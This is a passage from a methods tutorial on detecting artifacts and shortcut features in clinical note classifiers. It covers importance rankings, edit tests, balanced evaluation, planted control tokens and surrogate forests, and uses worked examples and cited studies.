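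The word "depression" could also be an artifact of the data set, which combines several sources whose labels, according to the paper, may be inconsistent. If one source took its posts from a depression forum or found them by searching for "depression", the word would partly identify the source. All three models learned from the same statements, so they would share any artifact in them. The overlap between their top words therefore doesn't rule out an artifact, although the paper argues that it validates the words' role.

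The explanations for other words are too flexible to count as evidence. The paper links "restless" to depressive states when the task is to separate normal statements from all the others, but to anxiety when the task is to tell the conditions apart. Either could be right, but the researchers would have had to commit to one if they had listed the expected terms beforehand. They also describe negative coefficients as suggesting a "protective effect", although a negative coefficient only means that the word counts toward the "normal" label.

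*Ordinal sentiment classification in cancer support forums*, by an overlapping team, interprets its top words more cautiously but leaves similar gaps. It links words such as "angry", "sad" and "hard" with distress. The regression's coefficients could support this link, but the forest's importance scores cannot. The data set's creators did not report how often the two annotators who scored the posts agreed, so it is unclear how consistently people would connect the same words with the same emotion.

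The emotional words at the top of the ranking can give an incomplete picture, as one of the paper's examples shows. A patient wrote with relief about finding a doctor who listened, and mentioned an elevated white blood count and a low red blood count. The annotators labeled the post positive, but all six models classified it as negative. The paper suggests that the clinical terms outweighed the relief. Such terms could affect the classification of many posts without any single term ranking near "lose" or "die".

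The data also lacked stable user identifiers, so the researchers could not prevent the same person's posts from appearing in both the training and test data. "Leukemia" and "husband" may therefore be important partly because they help the models recognize people who posted often, though the researchers interpret these words as context for the emotional language.

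## Testing whether a suspicious term drives the predictions

Turner and colleagues found an artifact by reading the word ranking from the first run of their lupus study. The top words included lupus researchers' identification numbers and traces of their writing styles. Because those researchers worked with confirmed lupus patients, these terms predicted the label at this clinic but would be useless elsewhere.

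Turner and colleagues deleted many of these terms by hand, along with the names of locations, and ranked the rest again. After several rounds the list looked more general, but "843identificationremov" still ranked 24th. It was left over from an early attempt to de-identify the notes. Since 843 is the area code for Charleston, where the clinic is, the token probably replaced part of a phone number.

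Not every odd string in the list is an artifact. "Phurin" (5th) is probably "pH, urine" after the software removed the punctuation and the word ending, and "25000" (16th) could be 250.00, the billing code for diabetes. Among the concept codes, St. Louis encephalitis, a misreading of "SLE", ranked 18th. Endoplasmic reticulum, a structure inside cells, ranked 23rd because "ER" also stands for emergency room. A clinician would reject both codes, but the first restates the label and the second reflects hospital visits. The analyst should look up a strange term in the original notes before deleting it.

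The forest's test accuracy of 95.25%, given earlier, was measured after this repair. A rule that counted anyone with a lupus billing code as a lupus patient scored 90.00%. Turner and colleagues did not report the forest's accuracy before they removed the terms, so it is unknown how much the forest had relied on them. The 100 test patients came from the same clinic, so any of the researchers' habits that survived the cleaning would have raised the test accuracy too. The team also trained forests on shuffled labels and got an average AUROC of 0.500. This rules out chance as an explanation for the forest's performance, but a forest that relied on the researchers' habits would have passed the same test.

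### Note length and the source of a note

Artifacts can be harder to spot than an identification number. In *Making sense of violence risk predictions using clinical notes*, Mosteiro, Rijcken and colleagues (2020) used random forests to predict violent incidents on a Dutch psychiatric ward. For each admission period, they joined the notes from 28 days before its start to one day after, and predicted whether the patient would be involved in violence during the following four weeks. This happened in 425 of 4,280 periods. The forests' AUROC was about 0.78 to 0.79.

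Word count, age and five dimensions of a text embedding were among the features that most often reached the forest's top ten. Notes on violent patients were longer on average. Nurses may write more about patients who already worry them, in which case length would reflect their clinical judgment. But a patient who transfers from another part of the ward may have more notes from the previous 28 days than a new arrival. The feature ranking can't show which explanation is correct.

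The study's results give a rough check of how much the length column mattered. A forest trained on embeddings alone had an AUROC of 0.782, and adding word count, age and the other structured variables did not change it. The forest therefore performed as well without the length column, though the embeddings may also carry information about length.

Combining notes from several hospitals creates another problem, which Ding, Sheng and colleagues call confounding by provenance in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023). If the share of positive notes differs between sources, a classifier can improve its score by learning which source a note came from. Their data combined 2,528 social history sections from pain patients at the University of Washington with 1,877 from intensive-care patients in the MIMIC database. Of the Washington sections, 41.1%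 documented drug abuse, compared with 19.8% of the MIMIC sections. The researchers attribute this gap mainly to how each site sampled its notes. A classifier that recognized only the source would still have an AUROC of about 0.62 on the combined data.

Any word that is common at one hospital and rare at the other can reveal the source, including ordinary medical words. An analyst who suspects such a term can run four tests, starting with the cheapest:

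1. Tabulate the term by author, site and date.
2. Remove it together with related terms, and retrain.
3. Add it to notes or delete it, and see whether the existing forest's predictions change.
4. Evaluate the forest on notes in which the term no longer predicts the label.

### Tabulating the term by author, site and date

Suppose 1,000 invented notes come equally from two clinics. At clinic A, 80% of the notes are about patients with heart failure, and at clinic B 20% are. The phrase "follow-up arranged" is in 90% of clinic A's notes and 10% of clinic B's, whatever the diagnosis. "Edema" is in 300 notes from clinic A and 100 from clinic B. The table gives the share of positive notes among those with and without each term:

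| Notes | With "follow-up arranged" | Without it | With "edema" | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clinics | 74% | 26% | 80% | 30% |
| Clinic A | 80% | 80% | 90% | 65% |
| Clinic B | 20% | 20% | 50% | 12.5% |

Both terms look useful in the combined data. Within each clinic, however, "follow-up arranged" is unrelated to the diagnosis, so it predicts the label only by indicating which clinic a note came from. "Edema" still separates positive from negative notes at both clinics, so differences between the clinics can't be the whole explanation for its predictive value. One doctor's template could still be responsible, so the analyst should repeat the comparison by author and by year.

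Small groups make these comparisons uncertain. Only 50 notes from clinic A lack "follow-up arranged", so the 95% confidence interval around their 80% runs from roughly 69% to 91%. The comparison is impossible if an author wrote only about patients with the condition. If the lupus researchers saw only lupus patients, for example, the analyst would need notes by other doctors to separate the researchers' writing habits from the disease.

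A related test is to train a classifier on author, site and date alone, without any words. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake news collection, uses such classifiers as an easy check. If they do well, the data set needs scrutiny. Hospital records can contain a lot of this kind of information. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes models for about 42.9 million hospitalizations that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team. Their results were close to those published for models with full records, although they had no laboratory results, vital signs or notes.

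None of this shows that a particular forest uses the author or site. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) likewise notes that being able to identify the hospital from an image model's internal features does not prove that the model's diagnoses depend on the hospital.

### Removing the term and retraining

Dropping a term and retraining, described earlier as a measure of importance, can also test for artifacts. It shows whether the hospital can have a useful classifier without the suspicious term.

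Removing one suspicious term is rarely enough. If the analyst deletes only a doctor's name, the retrained forest may use the doctor's phone number, pager code or favorite abbreviation instead. The analyst should remove every term that comes from the same source, retrain the forest, check the new importance ranking, and repeat if substitutes appear.

Finding all the substitutes by hand takes a long time. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a study of British employment tribunals, used a language model to sort 5,000 three-word features by whether they revealed the outcome of the case. Two legal experts independently checked a sample of 30. The list contained errors, but the researchers argue that a removal experiment can tolerate some wrong deletions as long as it covers most of the strong cues. To account for the wrong deletions, an analyst can compare the drop in performance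 with the drop from removing the same number of random terms with similar document frequencies.

The analyst can check whether the removal worked by training another forest to predict the author or site from the remaining terms. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* gives a pathology example in which hospital information was filtered out of a model's image features. The AUROC for recognizing the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for recognizing disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. A similar result for clinical notes would show that most of the site information was gone and that the classifier could still predict well without it.

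Accuracy on ordinary held-out notes is a poor guide to whether removing a suspicious term helped. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, studied words such as "Spielberg", which predicts a positive movie review because many of the director's films get good reviews. They separated test sentences where such words pointed to the correct label from those where they pointed to the wrong one. Where the words had been misleading, removing them raised AUROC by up to 20 points in one set of movie reviews and up to 30 points in a set of book reviews. Where the words had helped, removing them lowered AUROC by about 20 points in both sets. The words helped in more sentences than they misled, so the combined score gradually fell.

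Removing an artifact from clinical notes should often have the same effect. If accuracy drops at the home hospital, the forest had been using the deleted terms, but that is no reason to put them back. If accuracy barely changes, the hospital can use the new forest.

### Editing the notes

An edit test uses the hospital's existing forest rather than a retrained one. The analyst adds a term to a note or deletes one from it, runs the unchanged forest again, and compares the predicted probabilities.

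Deleting or adding words can reveal reliance that permutation importance misses, as in the earlier example of a heart failure clinic. In that forest, 40 of the 100 trees split on "dyspnea" and 15 on each of four template words, yet every word had a permutation importance of zero. Deleting "protocol" from a positive note lowers the predicted probability from 1.00 to 0.85, and deleting all four template words lowers it to 0.40, which changes the label to "no heart failure". Adding all four to a negative note raises its probability from 0 to 0.60, so the forest labels a patient without dyspnea as having heart failure.

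Edit tests also work for rare terms, such as one doctor's signature, because the analyst can limit the edits to notes that contain the term. Permutation importance tends to miss rare terms.

The analyst should edit the note's text and recompute its whole row in the feature table, because deleting one word can change several features. Deleting "chest" also removes the phrase "chest pain", and if the table uses length-scaled TF-IDF, the deletion slightly raises the weights of the remaining words. Adding or deleting a neutral word with a similar document frequency shows how much of the change in the prediction comes from editing alone.

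Lambert, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models to Screen Electronic Health Records*, ran edit tests on a language model that detects whether a cancer has progressed. Before training, they had removed the header "PROGRESS NOTE" so that the models would not confuse it with cancer progression. They then edited a small sample of records, replacing words with nonsense strings or adding new ones:

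| Record | Edit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Delete "progression" early in the record | over 0.99 | under 0.01 |
| Colorectal cancer | Delete the first two of six uses of "progression" | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Breast cancer, disease worse and patient in palliative care | Add "progression" to the first sentence | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Colorectal cancer, rising tumor marker and new chemotherapy | Add "progression" to the first sentence | under 0.01 | 0.59 |
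| Breast cancer, brain metastases | Delete the first "brain" | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The third and fourth records both describe a cancer that had progressed, but neither contains the word "progression", and the model missed them until the researchers added it. The word is clinically meaningful, so a clinician reading a ranked list would have accepted it. The edits show that the model depended on this one word so heavily that it overlooked other descriptions of the same event.

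The effects varied between records. Adding "relapse" to the first sentence of four records gave probabilities from under 0.01 to 0.94. Phrases such as "no evidence of progression" raised the probability to 0.22 at most, so negation had some effect on the model's predictions. A forest that counts single words would miss both the negation and the word's position in the record, and position had a considerable effect on this model. Since Lambert and colleagues chose a few records to edit, their results show that these effects can occur but not how often. An analyst with a forest can edit every held-out note in seconds and report the average change in probability, its spread, and the number of labels that flip.

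A large change in the prediction shows that the classifier relies on the term, which may or may not be a mistake. If "progression" is the only evidence in a record, removing the word should change the prediction. To show a mistake, the analyst needs an edit that doesn't change the correct label.

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, made such an edit to radiology notes from the MIMIC-CXR collection. Their classifier, a linear layer on top of text embeddings, labeled notes "finding" or "no finding". Notes on healthy patients often mention the examination and report no problems, while notes on ill patients name the disease. The researchers added the phrase "chest examination", which doesn't indicate whether a patient is ill, to every note. Recall rose by 2.1% for "no finding" and fell by 2.2% for "finding".

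This average effect is small, but individual errors can be serious. The classifier also chose "no finding" for a test sentence stating that both the chest examination and the radiograph had found signs of disease. Păduraru and colleagues wrote that sentence to fool the classifier, and real reports seldom sound like it, so the 2% shift better indicates how much harm the phrase would do in practice.

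### Telling an artifact in the data from a model's reliance on it

A word can predict the label in the notes without affecting a classifier trained on them. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built an automated method that tests the two separately. They applied it mainly to language models that read pairs of sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The method has four main steps:

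1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
2. The software tests whether each pattern is associated with a label in one part of the data, then repeats the test in another part. Patterns that pass both tests are possible artifacts in the data.
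3. It looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different label. If the classifier wrongly predicts the associated label more often there than in texts without the pattern, the pattern moves on.
4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, and a second language model checks the result. If the probability of the associated label falls by enough, and the fall is statistically significant, the software counts the classifier as relying on the pattern.

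The method selected ten patterns in the sentence pairs and confirmed that one language model, BERT, relied on nine of them and another, RoBERTa, on six. Both models had learned from the same data, so analyzing the data alone could not have predicted this difference.

The strength of a pattern's association was also a poor guide to whether the models relied on it. The strongest pattern, "always" or a similar word in the first sentence and "never" or a similar word in the second, had an odds ratio of 10.01 but failed the final step for both models. A pattern based on shared words had an odds ratio of only 3.49, yet removing it lowered the predicted probability by 15 percentage points. However, the first pattern may have been too rare to test well. It occurred in 1% of the contradictory pairs, and the reported average fall of 7.4 points was well above the required 3. It is therefore safer to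 treat the models' reliance on it as unconfirmed than to conclude that they did not use it.

In movie reviews, the software found strong associations for words such as "terrible" and "excellent" but confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express the sentiment the classifier should detect. But the edits had to preserve each review's meaning, so the rewriting model could replace "terrible" with another negative word. The test therefore shows that BERT did not need those particular words, not that it ignored them when they were present. The same edit could affect a random forest much more. Replacing "dyspnea" with "breathlessness" sets the "dyspnea" column to zero and raises the value in the "breathlessness" column, so trees that split only on "dyspnea" no longer detect the symptom.

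The edits sometimes removed several patterns at once, so the measured change can overstate the effect of each pattern. In an audit of 100 edited texts, 94 kept their correct label.

The third step is easy to apply to a forest because it doesn't require editing the notes. Suppose the forest labels 60 of 200 negative notes with one doctor's signature as positive (30%), but only 40 of 800 negative notes without it (5%). This difference is a warning sign that the forest relies on the signature, but it isn't proof, since that doctor may see sicker patients whose notes mention more symptoms. Deleting the signature from the 200 notes and classifying them again would show how many of the 60 errors depend on it.

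### Evaluating where the term no longer predicts the label

Testing a model at another hospital is the most familiar way to expose artifacts. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* compares two evaluations of an early model that the company Epic built to predict sepsis. The developer reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while an external study of 38,455 hospitalizations found 0.63. Models often transfer better than this. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* describes a language model fine-tuned on records from a sleep center in Bern, Switzerland. Its F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 0.92 on Bern records and 0.88 on American discharge summaries.

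If the classifier performs worse at another hospital, the suspicious term isn't necessarily the cause, because the patients, the definition of the label and the style of the notes may all differ. *Large language models outperform traditional natural language processing methods*, a study of inflammatory bowel disease, attributes the poor transfer of its traditional text models to differences in documentation style, but this explanation doesn't identify a particular term. Stable performance can also be misleading if the second hospital uses the same template.

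The analyst can get a more specific answer from the home hospital's own notes by choosing test notes in which the suspicious term is uninformative. In the two-clinic example, this means drawing 100 positive and 100 negative notes from each clinic, so that the clinic no longer predicts the diagnosis. Consider two simple classifiers, each of which labels a note positive if it contains one term:

| Term used | Accuracy on all 1,000 notes | Expected accuracy on the balanced 400 |
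|---|---|---|
| "follow-up arranged" | 74% | 50% |
| "edema" | 74% | 69% |

The two classifiers are equally accurate on ordinary notes. On the balanced notes, the first is no more accurate than chance, while the second loses only a few points of accuracy.

Ding and colleagues did this systematically with the notes on drug abuse. They trained logistic regressions on 2,000 notes, in which 50% of the University of Washington notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes were positive. In test sets of 500 notes, they varied the ratio between the two sites while keeping the overall share of positives fixed. For models that used the presence or absence of single words, the area under the precision-recall curve (1 for a perfect classifier) fell from 0.95 to 0.87 as more of the positive notes came from MIMIC. The models had learned something about the source of the notes, but they kept most of their performance.

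The researchers also tested an adjustment in which they gave the model each note's source as an extra feature during training. For each new note, they computed the prediction as if the note came from each source in turn, then averaged the results, weighting each source by its share of the training notes. This narrowed the range to 0.90–0.94. The adjusted models did 0.02 to 0.04 better when positives moved toward MIMIC but 0.01 to 0.02 worse when they moved toward Washington, so whether the adjustment is worthwhile depends on where the hospital expects to use the model.

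If balancing leaves too few notes, the analyst can report performance separately for notes with and without the term. Studies of chest X-rays do this for chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In one study cited by *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), a model's AUROC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one. Patients without drains most need a diagnosis because their treatment has not started. Some of the gap may be because their collapsed lungs are smaller and harder to see.

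### Planting a token as a positive control

If the check finds no artifacts, either the notes contain none or the check is too weak to find them. The analyst can measure how sensitive it is by planting an artifact:

1. Choose a string that appears in no note, such as "zqvterm".
2. Insert it into a random share of the positive notes, in both the training and the held-out set.
3. Run the whole procedure again, including text cleaning, training and ranking.
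4. Record the token's rank, then repeat with other random notes and other shares.

The token also has to appear in the held-out notes. Otherwise its column there is all zeros, so shuffling it changes nothing and its permutation importance is zero. It also matters that the token is inserted before the text is cleaned, because a token with digits might reveal that the cleaning step deletes identification numbers before anyone can see them.

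The formulas from earlier sections give the token's expected scores for 1,000 training notes, half of them positive. The last column shows how much accuracy a classifier that uses only this token loses when the token is shuffled.

| Positive notes with the token | Document frequency | Impurity decrease at a first split | Loss from shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.056 | 10 points |
| 50 | 5% | 0.026 | 5 points |
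| 10 | 1% | 0.005 | 1 point |

In the earlier heart failure example, "dyspnea" had an impurity decrease of 0.12 and "orthopnea" had one of 0.026. A token in 10% of the notes should therefore rank near the top, while one in 1% could easily fall below the terms that clinicians review, even though every note containing it is positive. If an analyst finds that tokens reach the top 50 only when they appear in more than 3% of the notes, a top 50 with no suspicious terms is only weak evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on rarer artifacts.

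If the token ranks low, an edit test can show why. The analyst adds the token to negative notes and runs the edited notes through the forest that was trained with it. If the predicted probabilities jump, the forest relies on the token despite its low rank. If they hardly change, the forest never learned to use the token, and the low rank is correct.

A single random token is easier to find than many real artifacts. The analyst should also plant ten tokens together in the same notes, to imitate a template sentence whose importance is split among its words. Another test is to plant a token in most of one doctor's notes, so that it overlaps with the doctor's other habits. The form of a planted cue matters for images too. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* describes an experiment in which uniform noise affected the early layers of neural networks and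 a small red square affected the later ones.

A token planted equally often in positive and negative notes provides a negative control. If it ranks high, the ranking is picking up chance.

### Why a predictive term need not be a cause

An edit test can show that a word affects the forest's prediction, but not what causes the disease. Deleting "insulin" from a note may lower the predicted probability of diabetes, but the patient still has diabetes, and doctors prescribed the insulin because of it.

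Wang and Culotta try to estimate a word's effect on the label itself. They call a word genuine if, all else being equal, it would help determine the label. For each word, they look for a sentence with nearly the same context but a different word in its place. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" is positive, while "it's rare to see a movie that" is negative, so "refreshing" seems to matter. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name in a similar context leaves the label unchanged. Using features of these matches, they trained a classifier to separate genuine words from spurious ones, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.82. The approach suits movie reviews because the words express the opinion that the label records, but the label on a clinical note usually describes the patient, whose condition doesn't depend on the note's wording.

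Albano, Di Maria and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Forests for Discovering Diagnostic Language in Electronic Health Records*, used a variant of the random forest that estimates how an outcome would change if a "treatment" changed. Their treatment was the number of times a word occurred in a hospital record, and the outcome was a diagnosis code. They compared records with similar other words, writing the effect as

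effect = Cov(W, Y | X) / Var(W | X)

where W is the word's count, Y is 1 if the patient has the diagnosis code and 0 otherwise, and X stands for the other words. Among similar records, this is how much the probability of the diagnosis rises with each additional use of the word. One more "insulin" went with a rise of about 0.07 in the probability of a diabetes code. For "levothyroxine", a thyroid hormone drug, and hypothyroidism, the rise was about 0.26.

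These are causal effects only if the other words capture everything that influences both the use of the word and the diagnosis, so that there are no unmeasured confounders. The researchers state this assumption and acknowledge that demographic information missing from the records could violate it. The disease also affects the words, which is a more basic problem. Doctors write "levothyroxine" because they are treating an underactive thyroid. Writing it once more might lead a billing clerk to add a code but could not affect the thyroid, so the estimate mostly reflects the diagnosis's effect on the word.

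The estimate for "bilirubin" shows how a causal reading can go wrong. The word, which names a pigment that the liver removes from the blood, had a negative estimated effect on diabetes. Albano and colleagues connect this to medical studies in which high bilirubin levels seem to protect against diabetes, but the word's count doesn't show whether the level was high or low. The database also includes newborns, who rarely have diabetes and whose notes often mention bilirubin because doctors check babies for jaundice. Including "baby" among the comparison words would help adjust for this, but the researchers left it out because it was one of the treatments they were studying. Other words may have identified some of the newborns, so the adjustment could have partly worked. Still, patient age is a simpler explanation than a protective effect, and tabulating "bilirubin" by age would be an easy way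 to test it.

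## Checking a classifier that is not a random forest

Many clinical text classifiers are neural networks, which don't have the splits used to calculate random forest importance. Researchers sometimes train a forest on the same notes and use its ranking instead, but that ranking describes only the forest. If symptoms top the ranking, the notes contain symptoms that predict the label, though the network may still rely on something else. In the earlier example of a heart failure clinic, "dyspnea" and the clinic's template words each predicted the label perfectly. A forest could split mostly on "dyspnea" while a network relied on the template, and the two models would still agree on every note from that hospital.

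*Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) compared the important words of several classifiers on three sets of texts. For one restaurant review, XGBoost, a tree-based model, shared six of its top ten words with a support vector machine but only one with the neural network BERT. Part of this gap came from scoring the models' words in different ways. XGBoost and BERT shared four words when the same explanation method was used for both. In all three sets, the important words of XGBoost and the support vector machine were still more similar to each other than to those of the neural networks. Two models' important words were not always more similar when the models predicted the same label.

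A larger comparison, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), used 24 tabular data sets rather than text. It compared models that made identical predictions, and in 35.4% of the comparisons the rank correlation between the two models' feature scores was below 0.5. The scores mostly agreed for models of the same type and differed mainly between types, such as trees and linear models. These figures may overstate how differently the models work, because the scores are imperfect. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that different feature scores are not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms. Even so, a clinically sensible list of terms from a forest is only weak evidence that a neural network relies on those terms.

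### Training a forest to imitate the network

A surrogate forest is a random forest trained on another classifier's outputs instead of the true labels. The method has five steps:

1. Collect notes that the network did not train on. They don't need true labels, so the analyst can use a large number.
2. Run the network on these notes and record the probability it predicts for each one.
3. Turn the notes into a table of terms and train a forest to predict the recorded probabilities.
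4. Measure how well the forest agrees with the network on further notes that neither model trained on.
5. If they agree well, compute permutation importance, using the loss of agreement with the network as the score.

The first step matters because a network can fit its training notes almost perfectly. Its outputs on those notes then match the true labels, so the surrogate becomes an ordinary forest trained on the labels. Recording probabilities in the second step preserves the difference between a prediction of 0.51 and one of 0.99. A forest that predicts probabilities chooses splits that reduce the variance of those probabilities instead of Gini impurity.

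Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, give the usual definition of agreement, which they call fidelity:

agreement = (1 / N) × Σ L(B(x_i), E(x_i))

N is the number of notes, B(x_i) is the original classifier's output for note i, E(x_i) is the surrogate's output, and L is a measure of performance. If L is 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise, the result is the share of notes that both models label the same way.

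High average agreement between the surrogate and the network can hide poor agreement on the notes that matter most. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from raw notes, but the analyst deleted all template text before building the surrogate's table. The network labels 150 of 1,000 held-out notes as positive. It responds to words such as "infiltrate" in 50 of them and to one ward's template sentence in the other 100.

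| Held-out notes | Number | Positive by network | Positive by surrogate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With clinical signs | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| With the template sentence only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| With neither | 850 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 50 | 90% |

The surrogate agrees with the network on 90% of the notes, but a surrogate that labeled every note negative would agree on 85%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.46. The surrogate reproduces a third of the network's positive labels. The other two-thirds come from the artifact that the check is meant to find, but the surrogate's ranking lists only clinical signs.

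The analyst should therefore report agreement separately for the notes the network labels positive and for each ward, author and site, then read the notes on which the models disagree. Here, those notes would all contain the same sentence. Building the surrogate's table from exactly the text the network receives would have prevented the problem.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested several kinds of surrogate on four real data sets, including records of 21,139 intensive-care patients. Agreement differed by up to 7% between groups defined by sex or race, and for some disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Giving the groups equal weight in training reduced these gaps but did not remove them.

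### Network outputs and true labels give different rankings

A forest trained on the true labels shows which terms predict the diagnosis, while a surrogate forest shows which terms predict the network's output. Comparing the two rankings can reveal, for example, a template phrase that predicts the diagnosis but that the network ignores, since the phrase can rank high in the first forest and low in the second.

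*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on a Chicago Police score that estimated a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. The data had 16 features, and the police said the score used only eight of them. The paper trained one model to imitate the score and another to predict the actual outcomes. The eight unused features, which included race and sex, had no importance in the imitating model but did have importance in the outcome model. An analyst who had only the outcome model could have wrongly concluded that the police score used race.

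Tan and colleagues used additive models, in which each feature's contribution can be plotted and subtracted from its contribution in the other model. They warn that it isn't obvious how to compare two random forests. A forest's feature ranking varies with the random seed, so the analyst can train perhaps ten forests on each target and take a difference between targets seriously only if it is larger than the usual variation among forests trained on the same target.

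### Close imitation does not require the same words

The police test worked partly because the unused features were not close copies of the used ones. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that a surrogate can match a classifier's predictions almost perfectly and still use completely different features. For example, if "dyspnea" and "furosemide" nearly always occur together in clinical notes, a forest that splits on "furosemide" can imitate a network that responds to "dyspnea". More notes of the same kind won't expose the difference, because the two words occur together in those notes too.

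Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the tool's scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, and that COMPAS seems to use age in a non-linear way, which a linear model can't reproduce. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same objection. This objection shows that the linear model couldn't settle whether COMPAS depends on race, though COMPAS may still do so.

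Tan and colleagues also imitated COMPAS, using a model that could represent non-linear effects, and race still affected the imitated scores. However, their test for missing features suggested that the data lacked some that COMPAS uses. The test checks whether the imitating model and the outcome model make their largest errors on the same cases. If they do, both probably lack a feature that affects the score and helps to predict the outcome. The test also suits a surrogate forest, because its table may leave out word order, punctuation or numbers that the network can use.

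Agreement on ordinary notes therefore doesn't show that the surrogate's top words affect the network. The analyst can check this with an edit test on the network itself. If deleting "furosemide" hardly changes the network's predictions, the word was probably a stand-in for something else.

### Importance over embedding dimensions names no words

Some researchers combine a neural network with a random forest. The network converts each note into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the forest classifies the notes from those numbers. As with the compressed tables described earlier, the importance scores then apply to these numbers, so a high score for dimension 312 doesn't identify a word.

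Yang, Men and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Augmented Symptom Analysis for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction*, used Bio_ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on hospital notes, to convert each symptom description into 768 numbers, called dimensions. They trained a random forest of 100 trees to separate high-risk from low-risk descriptions and plotted the ten dimensions with the highest impurity importance. They write that the dimensions "provide a great deal of transparency" but acknowledge that they have no direct clinical interpretation, so a clinician could not accept or reject any of the ten as clinically meaningful.

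The ranking is also unlikely to be stable, because the study had only 20 invented descriptions, with 14 (70%) for training. If seven of those 14 were high-risk, a column of random numbers would separate the two groups perfectly with probability 2/3,432. With 768 independent random columns, the chance that at least one did so would be 36%. Real embedding dimensions are not independent, but one could still easily rank at the top by chance. The paper labels its performance figures "simulated results", and the reported accuracy of 85.7% is impossible with the remaining six descriptions, where the nearest possible values are 83.3% and 100%.

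Chaturvedi, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification*, also trained forests on BERT embeddings, in their case to recognize ten diagnosis codes in MIMIC-III hospital discharge notes. With 600 notes, every forest reached at least 95% of the performance it had with 10,000. To find predictive words, they fitted a separate Lasso model to word counts, which is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They counted words with coefficients above 0.1 in absolute value as strong predictors.

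For diabetes, the top words included "diabetes", "metformin" and "dm", an abbreviation for diabetes mellitus. The researchers conclude that "models achieve robust clinical understanding with just 1,000 training samples". But the scores come from the Lasso model, a linear model on word counts, so they don't show which words affected the forest on embeddings. The two models may also have different input text. BERT can process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so if the software cuts off longer notes, a drug list at the end would be in the Lasso model's input but not the forest's. Two of the three words also restate the diagnosis, so they are weak evidence of clinical understanding.

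Some indirect evidence suggests that the vocabulary matters for the forests. Excluding hypertension, which was an outlier, diagnoses with 100 more strong words had about 0.04 higher accuracy with 10,000 notes, and those with 100 more weak words had about 0.02 lower accuracy. This trend is based on nine diagnoses and doesn't show whether any single word matters. If the researchers had fitted the Lasso model to the forest's predictions instead of the diagnosis codes, it would have been a surrogate for the forest, and they could have measured how well the two models' predictions agreed.

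### Explaining one prediction at a time

Other methods work on the network directly and give each word in a single note a score. Three are common in medical text classification:

- **LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes random words from a note many times, runs the classifier on each altered version, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients are the words' scores, so LIME is a surrogate for one note.
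- **SHAP** gives each word its average effect on the prediction when it is added to different combinations of the other words.
- **Integrated gradients** changes the input in small steps from a blank text to the actual note and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along the way.

*A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification* (Chen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applied LIME to a classifier of patient-safety reports, in which hospital staff describe errors and accidents. The classifier, a support vector machine on embeddings from the language model RoBERTa, sorted reports from maternity units into seven types and classified 95 of 126 test reports correctly (75.4%). In one report that it correctly assigned to "equipment or devices", LIME highlighted "our", "handle" and "or". The researchers call these words irrelevant, but two of them may be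 relevant, because "handle" can be part of a device and "OR" is a common abbreviation for operating room. Reading the words in the report would show whether they have those meanings there.

Two graduate students then judged whether LIME had highlighted at least one relevant word in each test report:

| LIME's highlighted words | Reports | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one relevant word | 93 | 78 (84%) |
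| No relevant word | 33 | 17 (52%) |

Irrelevant words are therefore a useful warning that a prediction may be wrong. However, the students judged whether words were relevant to the predicted type, so some of this difference comes from how relevance was defined. If the classifier labels a report about a broken pump as a medication error, the report's main words are less likely to fit the label. The 17 correct predictions without a relevant word are more worrying, because they suggest that about 18% of the classifier's correct predictions may have relied on words with no clear connection to the event.

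Rudin advises using a model that people can interpret in the first place instead of relying on such explanations. That would have reduced accuracy on these reports. The best classifier based on word counts or similar features, a logistic regression on TF-IDF weights, classified 84 reports correctly, 11 fewer than the classifier on embeddings.

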